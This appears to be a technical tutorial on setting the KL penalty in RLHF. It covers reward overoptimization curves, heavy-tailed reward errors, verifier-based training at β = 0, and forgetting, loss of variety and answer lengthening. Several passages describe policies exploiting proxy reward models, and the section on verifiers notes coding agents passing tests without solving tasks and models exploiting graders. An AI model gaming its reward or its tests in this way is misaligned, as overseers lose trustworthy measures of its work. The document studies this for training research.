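Gold scores are noisy, so the checkpoint with the highest of 80 scores is probably not as good as its score suggests, and it is worth scoring again on fresh prompts. If several neighbouring checkpoints score about equally well, the one with the smallest KL distance is safer, because drift can also damage skills that the gold reward does not measure.

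### How quality changes with drift

Gao and colleagues measured these curves in detail. They needed far more judgments than people could supply, so they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from Ouyang and colleagues. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and kept 10% of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

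The experiments used two optimization methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The proxy and gold rewards can diverge, as they did in a best-of-n test on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy reward was a sponge, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Results on single prompts are erratic (the best of 30,000 answers was a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55), but averages over many prompts give smooth curves.

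For PPO, the average gold reward followed the formula

R = d × (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL distance. R starts at zero for the untrained policy, and its unit is one standard deviation of the gold model's scores. The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly further drift counts against it. (Gao and colleagues write α and β for these constants, but their β here is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) They caution that the formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

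The peak is where the slope is zero:

a − b − b ln d = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1)

and the gold reward there is b × d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, d is e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, which corresponds to a KL distance of about 20 nats and a gold reward of 1.79.

| KL distance (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
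| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so there is little reason to aim for the peak exactly. Stopping at 10 nats gives up only 5% of the best gold reward. Going far past the peak loses more than half the improvement by 100 nats and all of it by 148 nats.

Larger proxy reward models made the decline gentler. When each was trained on 90,000 comparisons, a single value of a fitted every size, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Even a small change in b can move the peak a long way. In the example, reducing b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves it from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gold reward there from 1.79 to 3.09. A KL target tuned for one reward model can therefore be far too low for a better one, or far too high for a worse one.

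With a 12-million-parameter reward model, more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced the later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not raise the gold reward, while training once on 8,000 raised it substantially.

Policy size had less effect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both.

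KL distances are not comparable between optimization methods. Best-of-n has a KL distance of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Its gold reward also follows a different formula from PPO's, d × (a − b × d). Gao and colleagues chose that formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000. PPO needs a much larger KL distance than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to make it worse. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, although PPO reaches a higher peak. Best-of-n can therefore serve as an early test of a reward model, one that takes little compute because it requires no policy training.

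### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments with β = 0. They varied β in one set of runs, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. In those runs, the gold reward at a given KL distance was the same whatever the value of β. A higher β only made the policy settle at a smaller KL distance, an effect they described as "akin to early stopping".

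At a given KL distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. This widened the gap between the two, so the researchers left the penalty out of their other experiments.

If this result holds generally, one run at a low β with many checkpoints traces the whole curve, and runs at other values of β would only confirm it. A penalty would still be useful because it can hold the policy near a chosen KL distance. Without one, the policy passes through that distance, and someone has to choose the right checkpoint.

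Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be especially sensitive to other training settings. They also could not explain why PPO's clipping, which indirectly slows drift from the reference model, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Lambert disagrees with their result in *Over Optimization*, saying that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though reaching that distance may take more steps. He offers no experiment to support this, so Gao and colleagues' measurements are stronger evidence.

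Two later studies are relevant to the question, though neither repeats the original test. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) compared PPO with a method that learns the value of each possible next token and derives the policy from those values. They trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts and to answer in dialogues, varying β for both methods. At the end of training, the two methods reached nearly the same reward at a given KL distance.

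The sweep measured proxy reward on held-out prompts, so it cannot show whether changing β improves real quality. Reward did not rise steadily with KL distance, and Brown and colleagues attribute most of the differences between runs to chance. One run at each β is therefore too few to choose between neighbouring values.

Brown and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini judge the finished models' answers. It chose the new method's answers more often than PPO's at every β tested, even though the two methods had similar rewards and KL distances. The test used only 32 prompts per task, so the margins are uncertain. If the preference is real, models trained with different methods can differ in quality even when their KL distances and proxy rewards are similar.

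Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for less predictable answers and uses no reference model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using a leave-one-out baseline in place of a value model. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, training was stable for every model size with a KL penalty at β = 0.05, but every size overoptimized with the entropy bonus, whatever the bonus's coefficient.

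Slower training helped only partly. At a tenth of the original learning rate, the 1-billion-parameter model trained well, but it did equally well with the entropy bonus set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized even at a twentieth of the original rate, and cutting PPO's clip range from 0.2 to 0.0001 did not prevent it. To explain why the bonus and the KL penalty differ, Çağatan and Akgün point to how each responds to drift. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, while the entropy bonus grows when the policy's answers become less probable, so it can reward further drift.

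This is good evidence that a penalty tied to a reference model stabilizes training, although Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting with only one random seed. It does not contradict the early-stopping result, because they kept β at 0.05 and did not compare gold rewards at equal KL distances. The small model that trained well with neither bonus nor penalty also fits the early-stopping result, since a low learning rate over a fixed number of steps limits drift too.

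Their runs suggest that a KL target may not transfer from one model to another. The 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimized at KL distances that caused no such problem in the 1-billion-parameter model. In Gao and colleagues' test, the two policies peaked at about the same distance, but they shared one reward model. Changing either the policy or the reward model is a good reason to repeat at least a short sweep.

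### When reward errors have heavy tails

Choosing β by KL distance assumes that a policy close to the reference model cannot be exploiting the reward model very badly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this assumption can fail completely. Whether it fails depends on how often the reference model produces answers with extreme scores.

A distribution of rewards is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. For example, the distribution is heavy-tailed if that chance is 1/t³ and light-tailed if it is e^−t. The upper tail of a bell curve is also light.

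Suppose a policy behaves like the reference model except that it gives answers scoring above t more often, in a fraction 10/t of cases. Its average reward rises by at least 10 for any t, because 10/t times t is 10. The KL distance is approximately 10/t times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's frequency of such answers and the reference model's.

| Threshold t | Policy's share of answers above t | KL distance, heavy tail (1/t³) | KL distance, light tail (e^−t) |
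|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

As t grows, the KL distance needed for the same gain in reward falls almost to zero with the heavy tail but stays at about 10 nats with the light tail. The proof generalizes the heavy-tailed column by showing that, for any desired gain, some policy achieves it with a KL distance as close to zero as one likes. If the extreme scores are errors of the reward model, true quality hardly changes, because nearly all the policy's answers are still ordinary.

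If the reward r is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies can keep a high reward while their KL distance shrinks toward zero. No β prevents this, because the penalty is β times the KL distance and shrinks with it. The formula for the optimal policy also fails, because its normalizing constant Z, the reference model's average of exp(r/β), is infinite for every β. An adaptive controller does not help either, since these policies can satisfy any KL target.

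Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are light-tailed, a limit on the KL distance also limits the average reward a policy can gain. Under the same condition, they prove that lowering β makes the ideal policy's quality rise without bound if the reward model's errors are independent of true quality and quality has no upper limit.

This second result is hard to square with the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, where quality eventually fell. Gao and colleagues had worked out a simple case of independent errors themselves. If the proxy reward is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average a fixed fraction of a point of quality:

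Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

Quality would then always rise with the proxy reward, only more slowly, so its fall must have another cause. Gao and colleagues expect that quality falls mostly because the policy's answers move outside the range the reward model learned from, where a feature such as length no longer indicates quality. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that large errors occur together with low quality, but they don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

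Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were close to a bell curve, so they looked light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but that result matters less because no sensible reference model writes random tokens.

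Sampling rarely produces extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one was so improbable under Llama that using it for 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, a very large increase for a gain of less than 0.03 in average reward. A stronger search might still find a sequence that exploits the reward model more effectively, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the model's errors are also light-tailed.

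Even with heavy tails, PPO might not find the dangerous policies. It learns only from answers it samples, and a run of 256,000 answers would almost certainly never include one with a probability of one in a billion. The risk is greater if scores rise gradually from typical answers to extreme ones, because the policy can then move toward the extreme in small steps.

A practitioner can make the first check with little compute by scoring several thousand of the reference model's answers and looking at the upper tail of the scores. If a few scores lie far above the rest, clipping the reward to a fixed range rules out the catastrophic case. Clipping has a drawback when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would no longer have any incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

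### The case for β = 0

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied variant of GRPO, leaves it out of the objective, and *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows DAPO in this. DAPO also loosens PPO's other restraint, clipping. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) gives DAPO's upper clipping limit as 0.28, compared with the usual 0.2.

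The argument for β = 0 is based on the source of the reward, which in these recipes is mostly a verifier, a program that checks answers or runs tests on code. A verifier's reward is usually 1 or 0, so there are no extreme values for the policy to exploit. A verifier also applies the same rule to every answer, however different from the reference model's, while a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's text moves away from the reward model's training data. If drift does not make the reward less accurate, there is less reason to penalize it. Learning to reason at length may even require large changes to the policy, which a penalty would slow down.

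Lambert shows one such run, in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained directly from its base version on about a million episodes with β = 0. The reward climbed, while the KL distance rose and then fluctuated without growing out of control. The GLM-5 team removed the penalty to speed up improvement. When Lambert and his co-authors tested a small penalty for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, it made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they chose β = 0.

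The collapses in TMax did not occur below 5 turns of interaction and became more common past 10. Lambert attributes the main danger in such training to differences between the policy being trained and the copy that generates its data. Newer recipes therefore leave out tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two models. This limits the drift within each update but not the total drift from the starting model.

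*Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for keeping the KL penalty even when verifiers provide the reward. In its experiments, the penalty was a stronger and more stable way to prevent entropy collapse (the loss of variety in the policy's outputs) than DAPO's methods. The paper argues that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to base models without supervised fine-tuning, which have to change a great deal. To keep the penalty from holding back progress in long runs, the recipe periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimizer. The policy can then drift further from its starting point over the run while staying close to a recent version of itself.

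A very small β also differs from β = 0. With a reward of 1 or 0 and β = 0, all policies that are always right are equally good, including one that gives the same correct answer every time. With a tiny positive β, the ideal policy is close to what *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calls the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to correct answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged. A small penalty therefore favours variety among correct answers, provided that training gets near the ideal policy.

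Verifiers also make mistakes. A coding agent can sometimes pass the tests without solving the task, and Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes models exploiting graders, test harnesses and tools. A KL penalty only partly protects against this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how much the policy changes, but not in which direction. The penalty guarantees few exploits only if the reference model rarely exploits the verifier and the KL distance is small.

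The case for β = 0 is much weaker with a learned reward model. Gao and colleagues trained successfully without a penalty, which also saves the memory the reference model would occupy. But their gold model could score any checkpoint with almost no compute, so they could always tell when quality had started to fall. A team that can collect only occasional human judgments benefits more from a penalty that slows the policy before it passes the peak in quality.

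### Previewing other values of β

Each value in a sweep normally requires its own PPO run. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) describes a way to approximate the results of other values from a single trained policy and its reference model. It follows from the formula for the ideal policy,

π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1". Dividing by π_ref(y) shows that the ratio of the trained policy to the reference model already contains exp(r/β). Replacing β with β/λ raises that factor to the power λ, so

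π_β/λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [π_β(y) / π_ref(y)]^λ

The calculation requires only the two language models, not the reward model. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, and λ = 1 gives the trained policy. Setting λ = 0.5 approximates training with twice the β, and λ = 2 approximates training with half the β.

We can check this with the three-answer example from the first section. At β = 1, the ideal policy gave the short, medium and long answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, while the reference model gave them 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. For λ = 2, we square each of the ideal policy's probabilities, divide by the reference model's probability for the same answer, and rescale so the results sum to 1. Apart from rounding, this gives 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, the same as the ideal policy at β = 0.5.

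Real answers are too numerous to rescale together, so the method works one token at a time. At each position the code runs both models and combines their logits:

(1 − λ) × reference logits + λ × trained logits

It then samples the next token from the result. This is an approximation, because rescaling at each token doesn't account for how that token affects the rest of the answer.

The preview also assumes that PPO reached the ideal policy for its β, but real runs usually stop short of it. A λ above 1 then exaggerates whatever training changed, including unintended changes, so previews between the reference model and the trained policy are safer than previews beyond the trained policy. This favours doing the one PPO run at a fairly low β and previewing higher values.

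Running two models roughly doubles decoding time and memory, according to *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025). That is acceptable for choosing β but a drawback in a finished product. A team can use the preview to pick a promising value and then run PPO once more at that β. Alternatively, it can train a single model to reproduce the mixture's token probabilities, as *Flexible Realignment* does.

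## What drift costs in other skills and in variety

The proxy and gold rewards in a β sweep both score single answers to the kinds of prompt the policy trains on. A policy can do well on both and still lose skills that those prompts rarely exercise, or give nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. Practitioners have to measure these two problems separately, and a higher β doesn't reliably reduce either.

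### InstructGPT's benchmark losses

Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT models, and contractors preferred their answers to GPT-3's. After PPO, however, the models scored lower than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage; and French-to-English translation. The researchers called this an "alignment tax".

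To reduce the losses, they replayed old data. Alongside each PPO update, they also trained the policy to predict text from the pretraining data, so the full objective became

J(π) + γ × E[log π(z)]

where J(π) is the usual reward minus the KL penalty, z is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets the weight of the replay. This reduced the losses on every dataset and lifted HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, while the contractors' preferences barely changed. In a sweep of γ, one value reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP at little cost in reward. The finished models still trailed GPT-3 on both, and on translation.

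Raising the KL coefficient β worked less well. It significantly lowered the reward on held-out prompts, and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Using GPT-3 instead of the SFT model as the reference model gave similar results.

A likely reason is that the penalty measures drift only on the training prompts. Questions about a supplied text made up 2.6% of the customer prompts, so a policy could get much worse at reading comprehension while the penalty rose only slightly. The SFT stage may also have caused some of the drop, since the drop was measured against GPT-3 rather than the SFT model. In that case, a high β would only pull the policy back towards an SFT model that had already got worse. But using GPT-3 as the reference model did not help much either, which favours the first explanation.

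### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that predicts such losses, known as catastrophic forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they trained many models with SFT and many with reinforcement learning that used a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. After training, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of skills such as coding, general knowledge and common sense.

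Reinforcement learning raised scores on the new task and left scores on old tasks nearly unchanged. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old skills, most of all in mathematics.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues used a simple image classifier, small enough to train hundreds of times. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even number counted as a correct label for an even digit, and any odd number for an odd digit, so many different output distributions were perfectly accurate. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

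KL divergence on the digits predicted that loss regardless of the training method. A quadratic curve based on forward KL, measured from the starting model to the trained one, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Reverse KL, which PPO penalizes, explained 93%. The size of the weight changes was a much poorer predictor, explaining 34% to 58% depending on the measure. In the language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variation.

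A further test by Shenfeld and colleagues suggests that drift causes forgetting. Among all the labellings that would make the classifier perfectly accurate, they calculated the one closest to its starting distribution and used it for SFT. The resulting models forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning. How much a model forgets therefore depends on the distribution it ends up with. Reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting distribution because it learns only from answers the policy already gives.

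Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that reinforcement learning forgets less, but found a weaker link with KL divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on IFEval (following explicit instructions), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and Countdown (reaching a target number by arithmetic). After training on one task, they tested each model on the others, on competition mathematics and on two safety datasets. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points:

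| Training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

For the two smallest models, Chen and colleagues also compared each loss with the forward KL divergence on the training task and found a correlation of only 0.52. GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 in the smaller Llama model without any loss on other tasks, while SFT on Qwen's own correct MMLU answers produced a divergence of only 3.0 in Qwen and a loss of 14 points.

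Chen and colleagues' correlation of 0.52 corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a straight line, compared with an R² of 0.71 for Shenfeld and colleagues' language models, where a curve could fit the points more closely than a line. Chen and colleagues also pooled all three tasks, although KL divergences were far larger on Countdown than on the other two. Within a single task, their published values give correlations of 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, though from only six models each. KL divergence is therefore informative about forgetting when the prompts stay the same, but no single threshold marks the start of forgetting on every task.

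Even within a task, most of the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting comes from the wide gap between GRPO and SFT. Chen and colleagues used two kinds of SFT, one on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model and one on the model's own correct answers. In four of the six comparisons between them, the model with the larger KL divergence forgot less. So small differences in KL divergence between neighbouring values of β are a poor guide to which policy has kept more of its skills.

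Chen and colleagues also tested the KL penalty by lowering β from 0.05 to 0. The balance of gains and losses stayed about the same, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Most of the protection against forgetting came from training on the model's own current answers. Models trained with SFT also forgot much less when they generated fresh training answers at the start of each epoch.

Neither paper used a learned reward model, so they offer only limited reassurance for RLHF. With a verifiable reward, a policy that already answers correctly can't increase its reward any further, whereas a reward model's score can keep rising as the policy keeps drifting. InstructGPT also learned from its own answers during PPO, and it still lost skills.

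### Why a small β narrows the range of answers

A small β also reduces variety, because the ideal policy multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the odds of the better one are 1.1 to 1 at β = 1 and 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1. The odds are about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.01 and exceed 10^43 to 1 at β = 0.001, so practically everyone gets the same answer because of an almost meaningless difference in score.

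In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude that this loss of variety, known as mode collapse, follows from the objective, whatever algorithm optimizes it. Using a forward KL penalty instead does not reliably prevent it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that the ideal policy gives every answer some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that this rules out collapse. The proof is correct, but an answer with a probability of 10^−43 will never be sampled in practice, so it adds no variety.

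However, lowering β can increase variety before reducing it. One measure of variety is the effective number of answers, e raised to the entropy of the distribution, which is 3 for three equally likely answers and 1 when the policy always gives the same answer. In the three-answer example from the first section, the reference model has an effective number of 2.1. The ideal policy has 2.9 at β = 1, 2.7 at β = 0.5, 1.4 at β = 0.25 and 1.0 at β = 0.1. Variety rises at first because the reference model's most likely answer has the lowest reward, so a little training evens out the probabilities.

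With a verifier, the ideal policy keeps the reference model's relative frequencies among correct answers. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer with probability 0.45 and another with probability 0.05, and is wrong the rest of the time. At a very low β, the ideal policy gives them with probabilities of about 0.90 and 0.10. The first answer stays nine times as likely as the second at every value of β.

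GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward instead. The ideal policy gives answers a and b equal probability when

r(a) − r(b) = β × log[ π_ref(b) / π_ref(a) ]

so their method raises the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. In the example, at β = 0.05, the rarer answer needs a bonus of 0.05 × log 9 ≈ 0.11. They tested the method on language models and on a model that designs molecules, and report more variety with no loss of quality.

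*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, as Korbak and colleagues do. As a remedy, it proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their reward.

### Variety in trained models

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues measured the loss in practice in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO at β = 0.05. Each model then wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a sampling temperature of 1.

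They scored these summaries in three ways. The first counts distinct runs of one to five words or tokens, with a correction for length. The second converts each summary into a vector that represents its meaning and measures how far apart the vectors are. The third uses a language model to check how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other.

On the first two measures, the PPO model's summaries of the same post varied much less than the SFT model's. The third measure showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues also compared single summaries of different posts, and the PPO model's were only slightly less varied. Even this small drop suggests that the model was settling into one style regardless of the post. The reward model alone cannot explain the drop, because using it to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries left variety across posts about the same or higher.

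Kirk and colleagues then trained policies at β = 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, expecting a higher β to preserve variety. Instead, a higher β reduced variety and generally made the summaries worse, and they offer no explanation. The objective alone would predict the opposite, because the ideal policy eventually returns to the SFT model as β rises, and the SFT model was more varied. The cause is probably how PPO approached the ideal policy, so a team cannot assume that raising β will restore variety.

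RLHF's higher ratings might justify the loss. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the PPO models above the SFT models on Reddit posts, news articles and unfamiliar multi-step instructions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may still be better for work that depends on variety, such as writing stories or generating attacks to test another model.

### What to measure during a sweep

These measurements need no new human judgments. Run them on the reference model first, because it may already have the fault.

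| Cost | What to record at each β | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skills | Scores on benchmarks unlike the training prompts | Chance: with 1,000 questions and 70% accuracy, the standard error is 1.4 points |
| Risk of lost skills | Forward KL divergence on the training prompts | Comparing values from different tasks |
| Less variety for one prompt | Distinct word sequences and differences in meaning among 16 answers to each of several hundred prompts | Differences in answer length |
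| Less variety across prompts | The same two measures, on one answer per prompt | Changing the set of prompts between models |

The forward KL divergence takes little extra computation. The team samples one set of answers from the reference model and stores it, then averages log[π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x)] over those same answers for each checkpoint.

Length is a particular problem for the variety measures. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences when they tried the measures on instruction-following models, and they suspect the measures are better suited to short texts. RLHF models also tend to write longer answers than the models they started from. Comparing only the first hundred tokens of each answer would remove part of the effect of length.

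Measuring variety in a model's answers requires sampling whole answers, and the next-token entropy that many training logs already show is not a substitute. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in token predictions from variety in complete outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### When replay does more than a higher β

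Replay works better than the KL penalty when the lost skill involves text that the training prompts seldom contain, as with InstructGPT's reading comprehension. Replay trains the policy directly on such text, while the KL penalty barely measures changes in how the policy handles it. Replay can also restore a skill that SFT had already damaged, which a penalty measured from the SFT model cannot do.

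One extra PPO run with β raised tenfold can show which case applies. If the benchmark score recovers and the gold reward drops only slightly, the higher β is enough. If the reward falls while the benchmark score stays low, the next step is to sweep γ instead and use the smallest value that restores the score. Adding prompts that use the lost skill to the PPO training set is another option, because the KL penalty then also measures drift on those prompts. This should help only if the reference model still has the skill.

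## Why PPO makes answers longer, and what a stronger KL penalty changes

RLHF for helpfulness usually makes answers longer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested several remedies, including raising β to keep the policy closer to the SFT model, which should also keep its answers closer to that model's length. Tripling β nearly halved the length of answers on one dataset but had almost no effect on the other two, and it lowered quality on all three.

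### How much PPO lengthened answers

Singhal and colleagues used LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters and trained them with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They worked with three preference datasets:

- WebGPT has 19,600 examples in which people compared long answers to general questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forums of Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one.
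- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies in conversations. A language model wrote both replies, and the prompt for the worse one asked for something unhelpful.

For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps at β = 0.04. On 500 held-out prompts per dataset, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The evaluation cut answers off at about 256 tokens, so nearly all the Stack policy's answers must have reached the limit. WebGPT answers might also have averaged more than 230 tokens with a higher limit.

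A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, preferred the answers produced after PPO to those produced before it 58% of the time on WebGPT and Stack and 63% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues caution that the panel may favour long answers.

### Non-length reward gain

All three reward models tended to score longer answers higher, so PPO could have raised the reward just by making answers longer. To measure this effect, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average rewards of the SFT model and the PPO policy within each bucket. They averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers in it from both models, and called the result the non-length reward gain. The rest of the increase comes from answers moving into longer buckets, where scores were already higher.

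Here is an invented example with ten answers from each model:

| Length in tokens | SFT answers and mean reward | PPO answers and mean reward | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–119 | 8 answers, 0.0 | 2 answers, 0.1 | +0.1 |
| 200–219 | 2 answers, 1.0 | 8 answers, 1.2 | +0.2 |
| All | 10 answers, 0.20 | 10 answers, 0.98 | +0.78 |

Each bucket holds ten answers in total, so the non-length reward gain is the plain average of 0.1 and 0.2, or 0.15. That is 19% of the total gain of 0.78. The other 81% comes from having six more long answers out of ten.

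In the real runs at β = 0.04, the share of the gain not due to length was 2% on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is shaky because the SFT and PPO answers differed so much in length that few length buckets held enough of both. Stack's share is probably larger because its SFT answers were already near the length limit, which left the policy little room to gain by writing more, and because features other than length may matter more for technical questions.

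Anyone with a reward model and two sets of answers can compute this measure. A low share shows that the policy raised its score mainly by writing more, but not whether the extra text was useful. If longer answers contain more relevant facts, the measure still counts the benefit as an effect of length.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores the content of the answer:

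R = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

The reward is highest when an answer has the target length L, which they set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They compared training on this reward with standard PPO and with sampling eight answers from the SFT model and keeping the longest, which needs no training. The table gives each method's win rate against the SFT model, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

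| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward, with KL penalty | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, β = 0 | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Against the SFT model, PPO with a length-only reward did about as well as PPO with a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. In direct comparisons, which Singhal and colleagues reported in the first version of the paper, the length-only policy won 48% of the time against standard PPO on WebGPT and RLCD, but only 43% on Stack. The Stack reward model had therefore taught the policy something useful besides length.

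Without the KL penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD were much longer, but the panel liked them less. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive filler is improbable under the SFT model and so incurs a large KL penalty. With the penalty, the policy has to lengthen answers with text the SFT model could plausibly have written, which tends to be more descriptive. So even where β does not stop answers from getting longer, it can affect what the extra text contains.

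### What happened when β tripled

Singhal and colleagues raised the KL coefficient β from 0.04 to 0.12 and kept the learned reward models. Values above 0.12 stopped the policy from learning properly. Win rates here are against standard PPO, so 50% means equal quality.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
| PPO, β = 0.04 | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
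| PPO, β = 0.12 | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |

The higher β removed most of the added length on WebGPT. On Stack the average length fell by only 7 tokens, and on RLCD it rose by 3, a change too small to interpret, so answers on both datasets stayed long. Quality fell on all three datasets, and the policy kept less than half of its improvement over the SFT model.

The higher β also didn't make PPO rely much less on length. The non-length share of the reward gain was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. These shares are approximate because the paper's tables list different values for some of the gains (0.20 or 0.39 for WebGPT at β = 0.12), but they provide no evidence that a stronger penalty pushes the policy toward better content.

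Removing the penalty can have a much larger effect. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. The summaries were more than four times as long at β = 0 as at β = 0.05, and their win rate, as judged by GPT-4, was 42% rather than 58%. Extra length is itself a fault in this task because summaries are meant to be short.

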